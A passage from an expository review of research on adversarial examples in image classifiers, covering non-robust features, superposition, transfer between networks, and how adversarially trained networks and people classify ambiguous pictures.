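Here, f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. The ten networks differ only in their random starting weights. Any feature of the wrong class that they all recognise would raise the second term, so the search avoids it.

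Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with the next class as the label. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong class in the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gives the same wrong class in a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the pictures: correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the pictures: next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

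Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time but hardly affected a new one. A new network trained on the perturbed images also learned nothing useful about the correct labels from the perturbations, so it learned from the visible objects instead. Even with ordinary PGD, the new network gave the next class more often than the correct one, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. With PGD at an L2 limit of 2.5, it gave the correct class more often, at 33.2 per cent against 27.3 per cent for the next class. How much a network learns from the perturbations evidently depends on the attack.

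Nakkiran also created a task with no non-robust features in the data. Every picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could solve this task and withstand very large perturbations. But once a ResNet-18 had been trained to fit 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones, a tiny perturbation changed its answer for almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, it had to give different answers to nearly identical pictures. The network was robust after a single pass through the training pictures, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

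In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept these results. They say they meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing a network's mistakes would not be enough to make it robust. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations support their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations that do not transfer are also the ones a new network learns nothing from.

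This is a good answer, but it leaves open how many perturbations are of each kind. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four more networks with the same design as the one they attacked. If a perturbation changes the average output of these networks about as much as replacing the picture with one from the wrong class, it probably uses shared features. If it barely changes their output, it probably exploits a flaw in the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call a bug.

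On CIFAR-10, many of the successful perturbations exploited bugs when the limit on their size was small. Above a certain limit, most used shared features. Fooling a network by exploiting a bug therefore often takes a smaller change than by reversing a useful feature. Adversarial training protected against bugs at small limits, and attacks on adversarially trained networks relied mainly on shared features only once the limit reached about 32/255.

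The two kinds of perturbation also differ in how often their effect persists when the picture is changed. Crawford and colleagues cropped, flipped, slightly rotated and recoloured perturbed pictures, as they had the training pictures. Pictures perturbed by ordinary PGD kept the wrong label 95 per cent of the time, while those perturbed by Nakkiran's method kept it only 4 per cent of the time and returned to the correct label 86 per cent of the time.

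### Whether non-robust features are real features

Li and colleagues object that non-robust features are useful only to networks trained with labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Networks trained with labels on the non-robust version reached 65 per cent of the accuracy of those trained on the original photographs, and networks trained on the robust version reached 88 per cent. They then trained diffusion models on the same pictures without labels, and tested how well a simple classifier could name the objects from the models' internal responses. The classifier reached 14 per cent of the accuracy obtained with the original photographs when the models were trained on the non-robust version, and 86 per cent when they were trained on the robust one.

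They conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training. But the features came from a network trained with labels, so it isn't surprising that they suit labelled training best. Diffusion models might rely on non-robust features of their own. These patterns also help classify new photographs, which is all that the definition of a useful feature requires.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows that a network trained on unaltered pictures, all of them mislabelled, can still classify ordinary test pictures, so a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that wrong labels can pass on useful features as long as the errors that produced them were systematic. For example, a moderately accurate network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse on grass a frog. Another network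 that learns from this mistake will also connect green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

### Features that share the same space

The way a network stores its features may also make it vulnerable, but none of these experiments shows how features are stored. A layer with two units can hold two features without overlap by giving them perpendicular directions. To hold three, it has to let them overlap, which is called superposition. This is common in real networks. The last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, for example, has 512 dimensions but has to supply evidence for 1,000 classes.

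The simplest arrangement has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the strengths of the features in a picture. The network adds up the three directions, each multiplied by its strength, and reads a feature back by measuring how far the result points in that feature's direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the reading for the first feature is

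a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network can set the negative readings to zero and recover the strengths exactly. But if an attacker raises the other two features to 0.6 each, the reading for the first falls to 0.4, although its own strength hasn't changed. If both reach 1, the three directions cancel and every reading is zero.

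This arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together, as with most features in ordinary photographs. An attacker can produce combinations that photographs almost never contain, and when many features are involved, each needs to be raised only slightly. If 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising all of them by 0.05 changes the target's reading by 0.5. Small effects add up here as they do in the linear example, but across overlapping features instead of pixels.

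### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress 100 numbers, each representing a feature, into 20 units and then reproduce all 100. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them, with more overlap. Networks with more overlap were generally more vulnerable to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

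When Gorton and Lewis trained the same kind of network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, the networks stored fewer features. In the example they examined in detail, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. In these small networks, superposition increased vulnerability, and training for robustness reduced superposition.

The evidence from real networks is less direct because no one can list all the features that a ResNet stores. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet-18s than for an ordinary one, as they would be if fewer features overlapped. But activity that varies less in shape or complexity from picture to picture could also be easier to reconstruct.

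They also found that a PGD attack increased the average number of active features in the ordinary ResNet-18's last stage from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that an attack works by activating many interfering features, though a sparse autoencoder might also activate more features on any unfamiliar input.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues went further and predicted what the perturbations should look like. They gave small networks several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct answer was the class with the highest total. The networks had fewer internal dimensions than classes. For a network that multiplies its input by a matrix W and reads out each class along a direction w, the change that best moves the answer from class j to class k is

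δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The arrows in the network therefore determine how much the attacker should change each input, including inputs for classes unrelated to j or k. PGD found changes in nearly the same direction. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, its changes scored 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random changes scored about 0.

When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. An attack could change the answer only by giving another class the highest total, which made the new answer correct.

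The same experiments suggest that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks arrange their features similarly. When all the classes varied independently in the training data, separate networks arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of the perturbations transferred. That rose to 98 per cent when the classes were strongly correlated and the networks learned nearly identical arrangements.

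In vision transformers, the predictions worked well only when the network had few dimensions for representing the classes. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the eight classes that were neither the correct class nor the target. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but the network classified only 59 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89 per cent, but the correlation was only 0.16.

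A transformer without the narrow layer gave similar results. With a mild penalty on large weights, its responses varied mainly along 29 dimensions, and the correlation was 0.14. With a strong penalty, they varied mainly along six, and the correlation rose to 0.79. Overlap between the class directions therefore explains little about how an attack affects the other classes when an image network has plenty of dimensions. Features in earlier layers might still interfere, but the main experiments did not measure that. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition can cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary for them.

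### How the two explanations fit together

Adversarial training might make a network robust by removing its non-robust features, which would also leave fewer features to overlap. Elimadi (August 2026) tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (multiplied by 0.2). The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, the ordinarily trained networks dropped none.

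This makes the connection plausible, but the test is partly circular because Elimadi decided in advance that the weak features were the non-robust ones. These features were 30 times weaker than the others, so an attack of a given size could easily overwhelm them, and dropping them barely affected the network's performance. The networks also reproduced their inputs instead of naming classes, so the experiment could not test whether the dropped features predict a label, which is part of Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

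The two explanations still make some different predictions. If vulnerability comes from patterns in the pictures, a network with ample room for every feature would remain vulnerable as long as it used those patterns. If it comes from superposition, giving the network more room should help even with the same pictures. The same feature could then be robust in one network, where its direction is perpendicular to the others, and easy to disrupt in another. Superposition also predicts that a perturbation will activate many features unrelated to either the right or the wrong class.

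Two explanations could account for the result of the experiment with mislabelled pictures. One is that perturbations contain useful patterns from the wrong class. The other, which Gorton and Lewis argue for, is superposition, because a new network could learn about useful features from a perturbation that activates combinations of them. Neither explanation fits Nakkiran's black and white pictures well, because the data contain only one useful feature, which is very robust. In that case, the vulnerability came from memorising wrong labels.

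A direct test would change the amount of superposition in a full-sized image network without changing the data or anything else that matters. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this.

### The case that robust networks see more as people do

If adversarial training removes patterns that people cannot see, the features that remain might be closer to the ones people use. Reznik and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that support this, one by Feather and colleagues and one by Gaziv and colleagues. Both teams computed images to control the responses of adversarially trained networks, and the images also had the intended kind of effect on people. Feather's team used metamers, pictures made to produce nearly the same response in a network as a natural picture. Gaziv's team used robust networks to compute image changes that altered what people reported seeing.

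In Zhang and Zhu's *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), shuffling image tiles harmed adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones, which also suggests that they relied less on texture and more on larger structures. This doesn't show that they use the arrangement of a whole object, because a network that relies on large parts would also do badly when those parts are cut up. Adversarial training also had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score.

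Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), which used small pictures that two networks classified differently. When only one network was robust, people tended to agree with it. When both were robust, the pictures were often unrecognisable, so people's answers were little help in judging which network was closer to human vision.

### Pictures that divide robust networks

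Reznik and colleagues therefore looked for pictures that robust networks classify differently but people can classify consistently. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). To keep the pictures fairly natural, they searched the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs.

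Each search started with two networks and two classes, such as lion and golden retriever. An evolutionary program adjusted BigGAN's 128 random inputs and the mixture of the two classes, looking for a picture that one network would confidently call a lion and the other a golden retriever. It tried to minimise

−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(golden retriever)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two networks. This quantity is close to zero only if both are almost certain of their different answers.

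The experimenters used eight classes, including a bird, a frog, a lion, a race car and a container ship, which gave 56 ordered pairs. With six pairs of networks and three pictures for each combination, there were 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each classified 168 of them, with no time limit, by choosing between the two classes and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Every picture received ten judgements.

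People mostly agreed with one another, but each network agreed with them only about half the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network.

| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other people who saw the picture | 85.0–86.8% |

The average had to be near 50 per cent because the two networks always gave opposite answers, so each human answer agreed with exactly one of them. More importantly, none of the four networks did much better than the others. If one had categorised the pictures as people do, it could have agreed with them about 86 per cent of the time, while the others fell below 50. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with simulated participants whose answers followed each network in turn. The matching network agreed with them between 85.5 and 87.9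 per cent of the time.

Ambiguous pictures do not explain the result. When all ten people chose the same class, the networks agreed with them only 45 to 55 per cent of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48 to 53 per cent of the time, while the majority answer among other people matched theirs more than 92 per cent of the time. The two convolutional networks' answers were weakly related to people's once the analysis included how strongly each network preferred its answer.

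This test is unusually hard because the search targeted the weaknesses of particular networks. On pictures designed to divide other pairs, the same four networks agreed with people between 64.6 and 72.0 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2 per cent.

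The comparison with the 17 networks is fairer but may still put them at a disadvantage. Some have the same basic design as a network used in the search and may share its weaknesses. The pictures were also chosen because robust networks classify them differently from one another, so the gap between networks and people may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones were no closer to people. But all 17 were fairly robust, and the study included no ordinarily trained networks for comparison. It therefore shows that a large difference from people remains, but not that adversarial training fails to reduce it.

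### Why robustness does not fix the boundaries

Adversarial training requires a network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training picture, but it doesn't directly constrain the answers outside those regions. Suppose a photograph of a lion gradually changes into one of a golden retriever, and one pixel value rises from 40 to 200 along the way. If training allows each pixel value to change by up to 4, it covers values from 36 to 44 around the lion and from 196 to 204 around the retriever. One network could switch from "lion" to "retriever" when the value reaches 80, and another when it reaches 160. Both would be robust around the two photographs, but they would disagree about the pictures in which the value is between 80 and 160.

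A real picture has many thousands of pixel values, so the regions around the training photographs cover only a tiny part of the possible pictures. BigGAN can produce recognisable pictures of animals and vehicles that lie far outside these regions. People often agree on which categories those pictures belong to, but training for robustness gives a network little information about how to categorise them.

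Making the regions larger is only a partial solution, because a large enough region around a picture of a lion would include pictures that people call retrievers. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to learn what pictures of each class look like, as well as how to tell the classes apart. Such generative classifiers matched people better in earlier tests with small pictures, but it is unknown how well they would work for ImageNet's classes in a test like Reznik and colleagues'.

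### People are slightly sensitive too

Small perturbations also have some effect on people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations that fooled several networks at once, then showed the perturbed images to people very briefly. The perturbations made people more likely to choose the wrong class. They were larger than the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, and the short viewing time probably made mistakes more likely.

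In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations can influence people's judgements even without such time pressure. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when the pixel values had changed by only a few steps out of 255. The effect is much weaker than in an ordinary network, where a change of that size can produce a wrong label with high confidence.

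In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures that had fooled networks, including meaningless patterns like the "baseball" with red stitching, and asked them to guess the network's label. People chose that label more often than chance. This shows that they can recognise some of the features a network responded to, but not that they would make the same mistake themselves.

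The effects on people fit the idea that some perturbations contain real features of the wrong class. A perturbation that exploits a flaw in one network should have no consistent effect on human vision, whereas one that works on many networks is more likely to use patterns that people can also detect. But comparisons between people and networks may underestimate human vulnerability, because attackers can tailor a perturbation to a particular network but not to a particular person's brain. Nobody knows how easily a perturbation designed for one person could mislead them.
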